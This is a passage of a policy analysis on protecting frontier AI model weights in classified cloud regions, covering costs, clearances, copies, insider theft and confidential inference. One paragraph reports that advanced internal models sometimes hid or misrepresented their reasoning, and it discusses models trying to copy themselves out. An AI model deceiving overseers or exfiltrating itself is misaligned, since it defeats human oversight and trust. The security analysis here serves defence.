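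Three undisclosed costs could make the true premium much larger, and the first is staff. Suppose, for illustration, that a region needs 500 cleared engineers and guards at $300,000 a year each, or $150 million a year in total. That adds 17 cents an hour to the cost of each accelerator if the region has 100,000 of them, and $3.42 if it has only 5,000. A developer with a small system would therefore save a lot by sharing a region's existing staff, but would save much less on a system large enough to justify its own staff. This is a reason to use the regions for small jobs, separate from the shortage of chips.

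Duplicate systems have a similar effect. An isolated region cannot use the public cloud's tools for managing keys, distributing software, detecting faults and keeping records, so it needs its own copies. The provider pays for most of these once, whether the region has a thousand accelerators or a hundred thousand.

Idle capacity may be the largest cost. A public cloud can rent an idle chip to another customer, but a classified region has few other customers. An accelerator that costs $77,000 and lasts five years costs $1.76 per useful hour if it is always busy, about $3.50 if it is busy half the time, and $7 if it is busy a quarter of the time. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour would add only 16 cents an hour. A developer that reserved 10,000 accelerators for emergencies would pay for all of them while they sat idle, unless government users could borrow them and return them at short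 notice.

Developers also lose income on any chip they move out of commercial service. Demand for AI exceeded the supply of chips in 2026, and Anthropic had outages and sometimes had to limit customers' use of Claude at peak hours. Chips in a classified region cannot relieve this shortage. The loss is smaller for an internal-only model, since the developer would have used those chips for research anyway.

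Amazon's discounts would not change these sums much. It has offered up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030, but only to intelligence agencies that move existing work onto AWS. Companies with their own classified work can share a total of up to $20 million over three years through AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. That would pay for about 650 accelerators for one year at $3.50 an hour each.

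### New sources of secure computing

Other secure sites could relieve the shortage, but most exist only as plans. The largest is the AI Arsenal, planned by the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) request $29.5 billion to build a group of hardened data centres, accredited as SCIFs, and fill them with a first fleet of GPUs and supercomputers. These would replace what the department calls "scattered clusters" of GPUs. At $38 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, the money would cover about 300,000 to 380,000 accelerators, or fewer if hardened buildings cost more.

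A Pentagon official described the initiative as "government-owned" infrastructure in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* and said it would support AI across the federal government. These would not be commercial cloud regions, so a developer could use them only if the government allowed it. The programme could still help developers indirectly by moving military work out of the commercial regions, which would free chips there.

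The money was also doubtful from the start. The department made all of it depend on reconciliation, a procedure for passing certain spending laws by a simple majority in the Senate, and left the AI Arsenal line in its regular procurement budget empty. By July, leading Republicans on the committees that control spending had played down the chance of such a law, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026). The White House had separately asked for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, mostly for defence, but the closest item to AI was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the armed forces and would gain from more spending, as Lackey acknowledges, but the budget documents support the point about the AI Arsenal.

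CoreWeave also wants to offer a classified cloud for training and running models. In July 2026 it announced a plan with the defence contractor Leidos to run its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres. CoreWeave would provide the computing platform, and Leidos would handle accreditation and much of the security. Anthropic, at least, might find the technology familiar because it already has a multi-year deal with CoreWeave.

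CoreWeave has contracts for over 3.5 gigawatts of power, but The Next Web expects the classified part to be tiny by comparison. If the classified part equaled 5% of the gigawatt CoreWeave was using in early 2026, it would support about 25,000 accelerators. That would be enough for the research agents in the earlier example, but not for the experiments or a large training run. The companies had not signed final agreements and said the timing would depend on the government's needs and budgets.

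The Next Web argues that clearance, not chip supply, limits this kind of service. This can be true even if there is a chip shortage, as officials say, because companies such as CoreWeave have many accelerators but few accredited buildings have the power and cooling to run them, so more chips alone would not solve the problem.

One new classified cloud is already running. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, opened a cloud with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data, a classification that covers nuclear weapons secrets. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud authorised across the whole agency for such data. It will connect the agency's laboratories and factories and host its first projects under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for science. The agency did not say how large the cloud is or whether AWS added chips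 for it. The cloud shows that AWS can still set up a new classified service for a particular customer during a shortage, but it adds no capacity that a private developer could rent.

In late November 2026 the US Army invited companies to lease sites at nine bases for commercial data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). It will consider only proposals that include a power plant. These would be ordinary commercial buildings on guarded land, so a developer would still have to add the shielding, accreditation and cleared staff of a classified region. But the developer could plan from the start for the power and cooling of a large training cluster, which the designers of the older classified buildings did not do.

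## How a developer could get in and work there

A model can run in a classified region without its developer's staff working there. When an intelligence agency uses Claude in Amazon's Top Secret cloud, cleared Amazon staff run the service, and Anthropic's researchers do not need to log in. AWS says it does not share the agency's questions with the companies that supply the models. A developer that wants its own people to work inside the region faces a much longer procedure. The government wrote the entry rules for contractors who need to see government secrets, and the rules are poorly suited to a company that wants a safe place to keep its own secrets.

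### Finding a sponsor

To work in a region, a company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it is eligible for access to classified information. It needs separate approval to store such information on its own premises. A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting office or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it. The sponsored company must also need classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement.

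A developer probably can't get a facility clearance just because it wants better protection against spies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the clearance system for the defence department and 35 other agencies. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* lists the lack of an obvious need for classified access among DCSA's five main reasons for rejecting a sponsorship. DCSA also drops cases where the contract calls only for background checks or entry to a base.

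A developer therefore needs classified government work before it can get a clearance, and it could get that work by contracting directly with an agency. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put frontier AI on its IL6 networks and on others it calls Impact Level 7, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Anthropic, then in dispute with the government, was not on the list. Claude had reached the military's classified systems through a partnership with the defence software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A cloud provider could perhaps give a developer a similar way in by sponsoring it as a subcontractor on a classified contract.

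A limited clearance is also available for a single contract or circumstance. The requesting agency must describe a compelling need and formally accept the risk, and the clearance covers only that agency's information. This might suit an emergency in which an agency wanted to move a dangerous model quickly, although the company would still have to meet the other requirements.

There is no official figure for how long it takes to find a sponsor. The June 2026 instruction to national security agencies to work with willing companies against AI theft may help. An agency that wanted to brief a developer on foreign spies would have classified information to share, which could justify sponsoring the developer.

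### Clearing the company

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to send its forms and 45 days to send its key managers' fingerprints and background check requests. A senior manager, a security officer and the head of the insider threat programme must all hold personal clearances. DCSA returns 67% of packages because something is missing or incomplete, often a chart of who owns the company.

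DCSA declines to give a timeline for the whole process. Jones reports that no government document gives an average, but DCSA did release averages in 2022. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022), they were 155 days for companies with no foreign ownership concern and 266 days for those that needed some measures to limit foreign influence. These figures are old, and DCSA has since changed how it handles incomplete applications.

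The review of foreign ownership could be the slowest step for a frontier developer. DCSA examines suppliers, board observers and the partners in venture capital funds as well as shareholders. It may count a silent investor as a key manager if that investor can veto board decisions. The remedy depends on the investor's power. A board resolution may be enough for a minority investor without a board seat, but majority foreign ownership normally requires a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. According to White & Case's 2023 *FOCI Update*, cases involving foreign ownership generally take more than a year. A developer that has raised billions of dollars from many investors should probably plan for a review of that length.

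Some companies set up a subsidiary that does only US government business, as Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* explains. DCSA assesses the parent and the subsidiary separately, but it can decide that the parent also needs a clearance, at the same level or higher. For an AI developer, a subsidiary would also split the research staff between two companies.

DCSA can grant a company an interim clearance while it finishes its checks, but it normally expects any foreign ownership issues to be resolved first. Companies with unresolved issues are therefore the least likely to get an interim clearance, even though they are likely to wait longest for a full one.

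Some frontier developers may already have a facility clearance. The rules forbid companies from advertising that they have one, so outsiders can't easily tell. A developer with a final clearance could skip this stage, and other government agencies would normally accept the clearance.

### Clearing the staff

Researchers also need personal clearances. In the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, an initial Top Secret clearance for someone in industry took 243 days on average and a Secret one took 197, according to ClearanceJobs. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators took 97 days and officials then took another 126 days to decide.

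While DCSA is vetting the company for a clearance, it can also vet employees who will need classified access during a bid or contract negotiation. These employees may not see classified information until both they and the company have been cleared.

Hiring people who already have clearances would be faster, but few of them know how to train frontier models. Many foreign researchers could not get a clearance at all, because normally only US citizens can hold one.

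### Finding a secure room

Cleared researchers can log in only from an approved room with a private connection to the region. AWS says the traditional way of getting into a classified environment, which includes building a SCIF, installing equipment and getting the network approved, can take more than three years.

Shared facilities are meant to remove most of that delay. Westway, a company that works with AWS, rents out SCIF-standard space already connected to the Top Secret cloud. It has sites in Virginia (Herndon and Chantilly), St. Louis, and Aurora, Colorado, and planned to add one in Huntsville, Alabama, in 2026. None is near San Francisco, where several frontier developers have their main offices.

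AWS's promise of access within weeks is hard to reconcile with its claim that Westway's service cuts the time needed to bring in a customer by over 70%. A 70% cut to a three-year process leaves almost 11 months. The two claims may refer to different parts of the process, and "weeks" may apply only to a company that already has its clearances.

In September 2026 the Department of War (2026) announced a similar plan, the Secure Space Network, with about 50 mobile SCIFs for companies that lack their own. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user still needs a facility clearance. This can be a "non-possessing" clearance, which lets a company see classified material elsewhere but not keep any on its own premises. The arrangement is already common, and Jones cites a government audit that counted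 roughly 5,000 facilities with no classified material on site, 40% of the total.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* proposes similar help for small firms and universities, including a search for existing policies that prevent companies from sharing classified space. A rented room would suit a team of perhaps a few dozen people testing or running one model, but a research department of 1,000 would probably need its own building and have to wait longer for it.

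### Getting the software approved

A government official must also authorise the system the developer wants to run. AWS says the complexity of the rules often delays new technology by 18 to 24 months. It runs a free programme that connects companies with consultants who, it says, have cut AI companies' preparation from over a year to a few months. One of its partners, Second Front, offers an already authorised software platform and claims to shorten the process from years to weeks.

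These are sales claims, and part of the saving is in preparing the company's documents, after which the official still has to accept the risk. The consultants have also worked mainly on products that agencies want to use. A research group constantly rewrites its training code, so it would need an authorisation that allowed frequent changes within agreed limits.

The process is simpler if the developer only hands over a model for the provider to run. The provider already has approval for the surrounding service, and the new model can use the same machines, network and access controls.

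### Carrying in the weights

The best public account of a physical transfer concerns Los Alamos. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related reasoning model on the Venado supercomputer, for researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) dates the announcement to 30 January 2025.

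In May, OpenAI staff arrived with armed guards and carried in the weights of a newer model, o3, in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI had released o3 to the public the month before. By 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had announced that o3 was running on Venado, which had been moved to a classified network.

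The delivery thus came between three and four months after the announcement, and classified use began within seven months. Venado belongs to the laboratory and is not a cloud region, but a developer could deliver weights to a region in the same way. The case is a less reliable guide to how long an import takes, because OpenAI may have avoided some of the checks that apply to a system already holding classified data. Venado was still doing general science when the briefcases arrived and joined the secure network later.

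A courier can carry even a large model's weights into the region quickly. Delivering 2 terabytes in 12 hours averages 370 megabits a second and requires no network connection between the developer and the region. The developer needs a trusted courier, encrypted drives and a way for the recipient to check that nobody has altered the files. It would have to repeat the delivery for each new version of the model unless it trained that version inside the region.

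### Adding up the time

| Step | Published duration | What can run in parallel | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponsor | None | Building work and preparation of software documents | Code of Federal Regulations |
| Clear the company | 155 days without foreign ownership concerns (2022) | Checks on some staff | Holland & Knight |
| Resolve foreign ownership | Over a year for the whole case (2023) | Checks on some staff | White & Case |
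| Clear the staff | 197 days for Secret; 243 for Top Secret | The company's clearance | ClearanceJobs |
| Get a secure room | "Weeks" in a shared site; over three years by the traditional route | Construction, but not classified use | AWS |
| Approve the software | Delays of 18 to 24 months; preparation may fall to a few months | Preparation, alongside the clearances | AWS |
| Deliver the weights | Under four months from announcement to delivery at Los Alamos | Planning, alongside most other steps | Vox |

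A developer that already had a sponsor but no clearances would need at least eight months to get new staff into a Top Secret region, because their clearances take that long. This assumes that the developer has no foreign ownership problem, and that it rents a room and prepares its software while it waits. With foreign investors to review, the wait would probably exceed a year. If the software took as long as it usually does, the wait could reach two years.

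A developer with a facility clearance and a few cleared researchers might get a small team working in a region within months, which would be much faster than Nevo's two- to three-year national programme. A company starting from nothing, with many investors and an unusual software system, might save little time on the paperwork, but it would still not have to build the data centre.

### Unclassified weights in a classified region

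Classified regions exist for government secrets, but they can also hold the weights of a commercial model, which are normally a company's private property. They already run versions of Claude and GPT that anyone can pay to use elsewhere, because agencies use those models on classified information. A developer that wanted to store an internal-only model or do its own research in a region would need another reason to be there.

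A developer might get in by having the government classify its weights. Under the Department of Defense's classification manual, if a private company did independent research without access to related classified information, department officials may classify the results only if the government acquires a proprietary interest in them or the company asks for classification. A company that asks for classification keeps ownership.

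A developer could use this rule to make its own weights a government secret:

1. It would protect the weights and submit the question to a suitable government office.
2. An official with the authority to classify that kind of information would decide whether the weights qualified, and issue instructions for handling them.
3. The office would check whether the company had a facility clearance and approval to store classified material. If not, it would advise whether to start the clearance process.

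If the company refused to go through clearance and the government had no proprietary interest, the office could not classify the weights. It could still consider other restrictions, such as export controls.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have asked for this. The department wrote the rule with its contractors' research in mind, and it is unclear how an official would apply it to a general-purpose model. The weights would have to qualify as national security information, which is easier to argue for a model that can design weapons than for one that is merely expensive. Asking would make sense only for a model the company used only internally, because it could not keep serving classified weights from commercial data centres.

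The other possibility is to make the developer's work part of a government project. For example, an agency might hire the company to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and supply classified information for the tests. The company would then need the weights in the region to do ordinary contract work. The contract would cover the tests, but not necessarily the developer's research on its next model.

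### What Amazon's Secret Cloud for Industry changed

Until June 2026, defence contractors generally had to run their own classified work on machines at their premises, even though the government could use Amazon's Secret regions. AWS Secret Cloud for Industry opened those regions to them. MeriTalk reported that the service followed several years of work with DISA and DCSA, and that each contractor gets its own tenancy, a separate area within a region the military also uses. For now the service runs only in Secret-East.

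The service is open to organisations in the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government supervises companies that handle its secrets. The eligible organisations Amazon names are defence contractors, federally funded research centres and university research centres under DCSA's oversight. A frontier developer with a facility clearance could probably qualify. It would also need a secure facility from which to connect and DCSA's approval for its system.

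Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) reported that the service is designed to cut the time needed to set up a classified cloud environment from months to days. This does not include the time needed to get clearances.

Amazon describes the service as being for "contractor-owned classified workloads", so a developer's own research could be eligible, but it would have to be classified. Research for a classified contract would clearly qualify, but training the next commercial model would qualify only if the government agreed to classify it. Amazon has not said whether a customer could run unclassified research alongside its classified work, and a developer would have to settle that with DCSA.

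A similar limit applies at the Top Secret level, where AWS includes private industry among its cloud's users, but as "mission partners" of the agencies it serves. So the new service has removed a rule about who owns the work, but it has not opened the regions to every company that wants stronger security.

### How quickly models arrive

Models that agencies want to use reach the classified regions much faster than they once did.

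| Model | Public release | Arrival in a classified region | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, May 2024 | About 14 months |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Amazon's Top Secret cloud, around the start of 2025 | Probably two to four months |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds, January 2026 | About five weeks |

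Microsoft announced the GPT-4 service in Fortune's *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (2024). Quartz reported that the company had spent 18 months on the project, including overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa, so the project must have begun before GPT-4's public release. When the model went live, the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it, so they could not use it on real secrets until more than 14 months after the public release.

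The date for Claude is less certain. Amazon's undated announcement mentioned further launches to come "throughout 2025", which suggests that the model became available around the start of 2025.

The improvement at Microsoft is clearer because it involves only one provider. Microsoft credited demand from government customers for an accelerated schedule when it announced GPT-5.2 for its classified clouds. Much of the earlier delay probably came from building the first service of its kind, which later models could reuse. Newer models can still arrive late if they need chips that the region lacks.

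A developer might take less than five weeks, since it has the weights before the public release and could prepare the transfer while still testing the model. But these delays are for a finished model that the provider runs for the government, so they are weak evidence of how soon a developer's researchers could also get in.

### What researchers would lose

Experience at Los Alamos suggests that isolating a model doesn't make it unpleasant to use. Scientists there use o3 from their desktop computers much as other people use a chatbot. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming.

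Repurposing Venado caused more trouble, because the move to a secure network cut off several scientific projects that had been running on it. This was a major reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. A developer might likewise need two clusters, one inside the region for its protected model and one outside for everything else.

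Its staff would be divided in the same way. A cleared engineer who hit an obscure bug in the training software could not show it to the foreign colleague who wrote the code. The two might recreate the bug on a small unprotected model, but some bugs appear only at full scale. Managers would also have to choose which projects to move inside long before they knew which would matter, because clearing another researcher takes more than six months.

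Outside software and data would arrive more slowly. Researchers download software libraries and data sets, and their AI agents search the web. Inside a region, someone has to bring in each item and check it for hidden code. A developer could copy a large store of material in advance and refresh it on a schedule, but its researchers would be working with older versions between updates.

The provider's own tools can lag too. Amazon's AI service opened in the Top Secret cloud without its features for connecting a model to a customer's documents and for letting it act as an agent. In January 2026 Microsoft was still planning better support for agents in its classified clouds. Frontier researchers who depend on agents would notice such gaps more than analysts who want a report summarised.

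Results are the hardest thing to move out of the region. Even if the weights were unclassified, someone would have to check outgoing files for secrets that might have been added there. If 1,000 researchers each sent out five files a day and each check took ten minutes, the developer would need about 104 full-time reviewers. It could reduce that number by releasing simple measurements automatically, though an attacker could try to hide data in those too.

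If the weights were classified, anything that revealed part of them might be classified too. The Department of Defense's manual requires anyone writing a document that reveals classified information to check it against official guidance, mark each portion with its classification and record the sources. When someone thinks a new finding may need classification, the responsible official has 30 days to decide, and the author must protect the finding in the meantime. Colleagues outside could therefore wait up to a month for a result they need for their next experiment.

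These losses might be small for a team that studies one finished model, since it needs few imports and produces short reports. But a team building the next model could not avoid the delays, because it changes its code, data and staff too often. This is also why the Anthropic employee quoted earlier expected strict security to slow development so much.

### Training on classified data

The Pentagon has its own reason to bring AI companies into classified facilities. In 2026 it was reportedly planning to have them train versions of their models on classified data. According to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the training would take place in a secure data centre approved for classified government projects. A model trained on secret records could give better answers about situations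 that resemble past events unknown to the public.

The plan appears to involve copies of existing models, so the work would be fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on a finished model) rather than frontier training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. Fine-tuning the two-trillion-parameter example model on a billion tokens, roughly 750 million words, would take about 1.2 × 10^22 operations if every parameter were active. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1,000 accelerators could finish in under four hours. A frontier run of 10^27 operations would need about 80,000 times as much computing.

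If the plan goes ahead, it would still help a developer that wanted to work in a region. The developer's staff would have a legitimate need for classified information, which would be grounds for clearances. The developer and the government would also gain practice bringing weights and training software into a secure site, and some approvals might carry over to later projects.

The fine-tuned model would be of little use to the developer's commercial business. It might reproduce secrets from its training data, so the company probably could not take it back out. The rule that protects independent research from classification would probably not cover the model, because it applies only to work done without access to related classified information. A developer that wanted to stay free to use its model and research commercially would have to bring in a separate copy for the Pentagon and keep its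 own research away from the classified data.

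## Which copies of a model the move would protect

A developer that puts a model into a classified region usually has copies of the weights elsewhere. If one of those copies is in an ordinary data centre, a thief doesn't need to break into the region. How much the region reduces the risk of theft therefore depends on what happens to the other copies, which a developer can control far more easily for some models than for others.

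### Why one secure copy changes little

Suppose a developer keeps copies of a model in one classified region, where the chance of theft is 1% a year, and in ten ordinary data centres, where it is 5% a year at each. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody steals the model in a year is 0.99 × 0.95^10, or about 59%, so the chance of theft is about 41%. Deleting the copy in the classified region would only lower that to about 40%.

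| Where the developer keeps the model | Chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|
| One classified region and ten ordinary sites | 41% |
| Ten ordinary sites | 40% |
| One classified region and nine ordinary sites | 38% |
| One ordinary site | 5% |
| One classified region | 1% |

Here, a "copy" means all instances of the weights behind the same set of defences. A developer with 1,000 researchers might load the weights onto several hundred sets of chips, but these count as one copy if they share the same guards and network boundary.

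The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025 (the Meta and Mistral cases were leaks), but warned that AI data centres may not withstand the strongest attackers.

Real risks are also correlated. One provider may run several of the sites with the same software, so a single flaw could open them all. This makes the total chance of loss lower than the table suggests. In the extreme case, where a thief can get into all ten ordinary sites or none, the total is about 6% with the secure copy and 5% without it. But the total can never be lower than the risk at the weakest site, and the secure copy still barely changes it.

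Most of the improvement in the table comes from having fewer copies. Going from ten ordinary sites to one cuts the risk from 40% to 5%, and a developer could do that without a classified region. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations, perhaps the data centre that trained it and a few others, though the purpose there is to let inspectors monitor how people use the model.

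### Public models and their government variants

A model on public sale is the hardest to confine. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists 33 ordinary Amazon regions from which customers can call the model. Amazon may hold far fewer than 33 copies of the weights, because it can pass requests between regions. But customers can keep their requests within a single region in four of them (Virginia, Ireland, Sweden and Australia), so those four must hold the weights. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists six regions in the United States and Canada that can process requests for that earlier model.

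Those are only Amazon's copies. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that Anthropic spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Its weights are therefore probably in several companies' data centers. To protect a public model by moving it, Anthropic would have to withdraw it from all of those data centers and give up the income it earns there.

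Restricting who may use a model doesn't necessarily limit how many data centres it runs in. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to selected customers, but its *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* lists the model with a global profile, a setting that lets Amazon send requests to regions around the world.

Agencies still have a good reason to run public models in classified regions, because doing so protects their own questions and documents no matter how many copies of the model exist elsewhere.

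Moving a government variant of a public model to a classified region does little to protect the model's general abilities, because a thief can steal the commercial copy instead. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has a government profile alongside its commercial ones, according to AWS. That profile is for unclassified work, but a classified deployment of a public model has the same weakness.

If the government has trained its variant further on secret records, the region protects whatever that training added. This could matter a great deal to the agency, but much less to a developer worried about losing its model. A variant might also refuse fewer requests than the commercial version, but that gives a thief little extra reason to break into the region. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are in the weights, and someone who has the weights could strip them out.

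### Internal-only models

An internal-only model could gain much more, because the developer decides where every copy goes. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

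Unreleased models are already valuable. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and sources told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. A thief would presumably rather steal the weights of one of these than those of a public model.

Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. This is a fair objection to treating non-release as a security measure, because an unreleased model may still sit in an ordinary commercial data centre, and hundreds of the developer's employees may have some access to it.

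The reply also covers dangers unrelated to theft. According to Mills, researchers found that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. A classified region would not stop a model from deceiving its users, but the region's isolation might make it harder for the model to attack outside systems or copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to do this as a kind of insider, and expect much of the defence against it to overlap with that against states.

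To get the full benefit, a developer would have to train, test and use the model inside the region from the beginning. But no existing region seems to have enough chips for frontier training, so an internal-only model would probably start in an ordinary data centre and move later. It would then share some of the problems of a model that its developer withdraws after training.

### Models withdrawn after training

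An emergency move into a region can't undo a theft that has already happened. How much this matters depends on how widely the developer had spread the model. Suppose ten ordinary sites, each with a 5% annual chance of theft, held the model for three months before the developer moved it into a region and destroyed the other copies. There would be a 12% chance that someone had stolen it before the move. Over two years, including those three months, the total chance of theft would be about 14%, compared with 64% if the developer left all ten copies in place. Most of that 14% comes from the first three months, and a developer that suspected a model might turn out to be dangerous could reduce that part of the risk by keeping it at one site until the tests were finished.

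The move might also attract attackers. Once a foreign intelligence service learns that a company has rushed a model into a classified facility, it has good reason to look for copies the company forgot.

### Checkpoints, backups and distilled versions

Forgotten copies could include the checkpoints engineers save during training, the backups they keep, and the smaller or specialised versions they make for testing. A developer would have to find all of these before it could rely on the region to protect the model.

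| What might remain outside | What a thief could do with it | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoints | Run the model or finish training it | Move the few it needs and destroy the rest |
| Backups | Run the finished model | Keep them at an equally secure site |
| Compressed and fine-tuned versions | Run a model that may be nearly as capable | Protect them like the original |
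| Distilled versions | Run a weaker model with some of the same abilities | Test each one separately before using it outside |
| Saved answers | Train a distilled version | Limit and review what leaves |

If the only copy of a model is in one region, a fire or an attack could destroy it. A second copy in another accredited region would add perhaps another 1% a year to the risk of theft, much less than a backup in ordinary storage would add.

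Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another's answers. A developer might keep its best model internal and sell a distilled version, which would bring in money without exposing the original weights. But anyone who stole the distilled version would get some of the original's abilities, possibly including the dangerous ones. Thiergart and colleagues list a protected model's outputs among the assets to secure, because a rival could use them for distillation.

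A limit on outbound data can make stealing the weights very slow, but it does little to prevent someone from training an imitation on the model's answers. RAND's example for SL4 would let 100 gigabytes a year leave a system that holds a 2-terabyte model. At about four bytes a token, that is 25 billion tokens of text, or 25 times the data in the earlier fine-tuning example. The developer would have to control who receives the answers as well as how many leave.

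The developer would also have trouble proving that it had found every copy. Logs of large transfers would help, but only if it had kept good ones from the start of training. Encrypting every saved copy from the start would help more, because the developer could then destroy the keys to copies it no longer wanted, including any it had lost track of.

### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Even if only one copy is left, someone has to run the machines that hold it, and that operator is a security risk. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic had overlooked this risk in the ordinary cloud, and that a model's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them.

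The argument concerned version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025. It set out AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a security standard on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the standard as partly meant to stop people from obtaining weights illicitly. Anthropic promised strong protection against several groups, including "corporate espionage teams", but not against "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as insiders with access to systems that process the weights.

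Habryka reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft must hold Claude's weights in many ordinary data centres, because they sell access to Claude in so many places. A senior executive at one of them could order a team to take the weights. The team could alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled. The team would then have "virtually unlimited physical access" and could read the weights from the machine's memory. Habryka also cited *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on defending against such attacks, and took its recommendations as a sign that ordinary data centres did not yet follow them.

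Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, estimating about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka's main complaint was that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the policy did not cover the threat Habryka described. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable.

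Much of the argument was then about who counted as an "insider". Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's own employees and perhaps its contractors. Karnofsky had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, including some at partner companies, and doubted that partners had thousands of such people. Staff who had only physical access to the machines still counted as attackers whom Anthropic had promised to resist. Karnofsky guessed that they would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but was not personally confident.

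The definition affects how many people a developer has to trust. Habryka estimated that a broad definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. If each person had a one in 10,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or helping a thief, the yearly risk would be 22% with 2,500 people and less than 1% with 75.

Neither side proved its case about the machines, because Anthropic published no details of its arrangements and Habryka relied on general knowledge of data centres without testing a real one. The question of a broken promise is mostly moot since version 3.0 replaced the policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but a host might still be able to take the weights.

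### What changes inside a classified region

A classified region would move this risk to a smaller, better-vetted group at the same provider. Habryka was arguing about ordinary data centres and assumed that high-security government clouds took much more extensive precautions.

A theft ordered by the provider's own executives would be considerably harder in a classified region. The executives would need help from cleared staff in a guarded building, and the company could lose its classified business if the government found out. Some risk would remain because a provider with a facility clearance must have cleared senior managers, and some of them may be the people best placed to order a theft. The three large providers also develop their own AI models, which gives them a motive that a provider without AI models would lack.

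The vetting would do less to stop an administrator who had already passed it, as Snowden had.

A developer may also find it harder to check its cloud provider's security, and would have to rely on the government for some of that oversight. It can negotiate visits by its own security team to a commercial data centre, but in a classified region the visitors would need clearances, and the provider might not be allowed to show them its security plan.

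### How confidential inference could reduce the risk

Confidential inference takes a different approach, which is to keep the weights unreadable to the people who run the machines. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the finished weights and gives the provider only the encrypted file.
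2. The provider's machine starts the trusted environment, which produces a signed record of the code it is running.
3. A separate key server checks the record. If the code is the approved version, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that environment can read.
4. The environment decrypts the weights, runs the model and lets out only the answers.

An administrator who copied the file from storage would get only encrypted data. That data would still have some value to a state willing to wait until it obtained the key or learned to break the encryption.

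The protection depends heavily on who controls the key server. The cloud provider's own key service is the easiest choice, but it would in principle let the provider decrypt the weights, as could an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account and changed the access rules. In the public cloud, a developer can avoid this by running the server on its own premises and connecting over the internet. A classified region has no internet link, so the developer would have to install its own server inside the region or create the keys within the trusted environment. RAND in effect requires the second option at SL4 and SL5, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is difficult to build with some current products.

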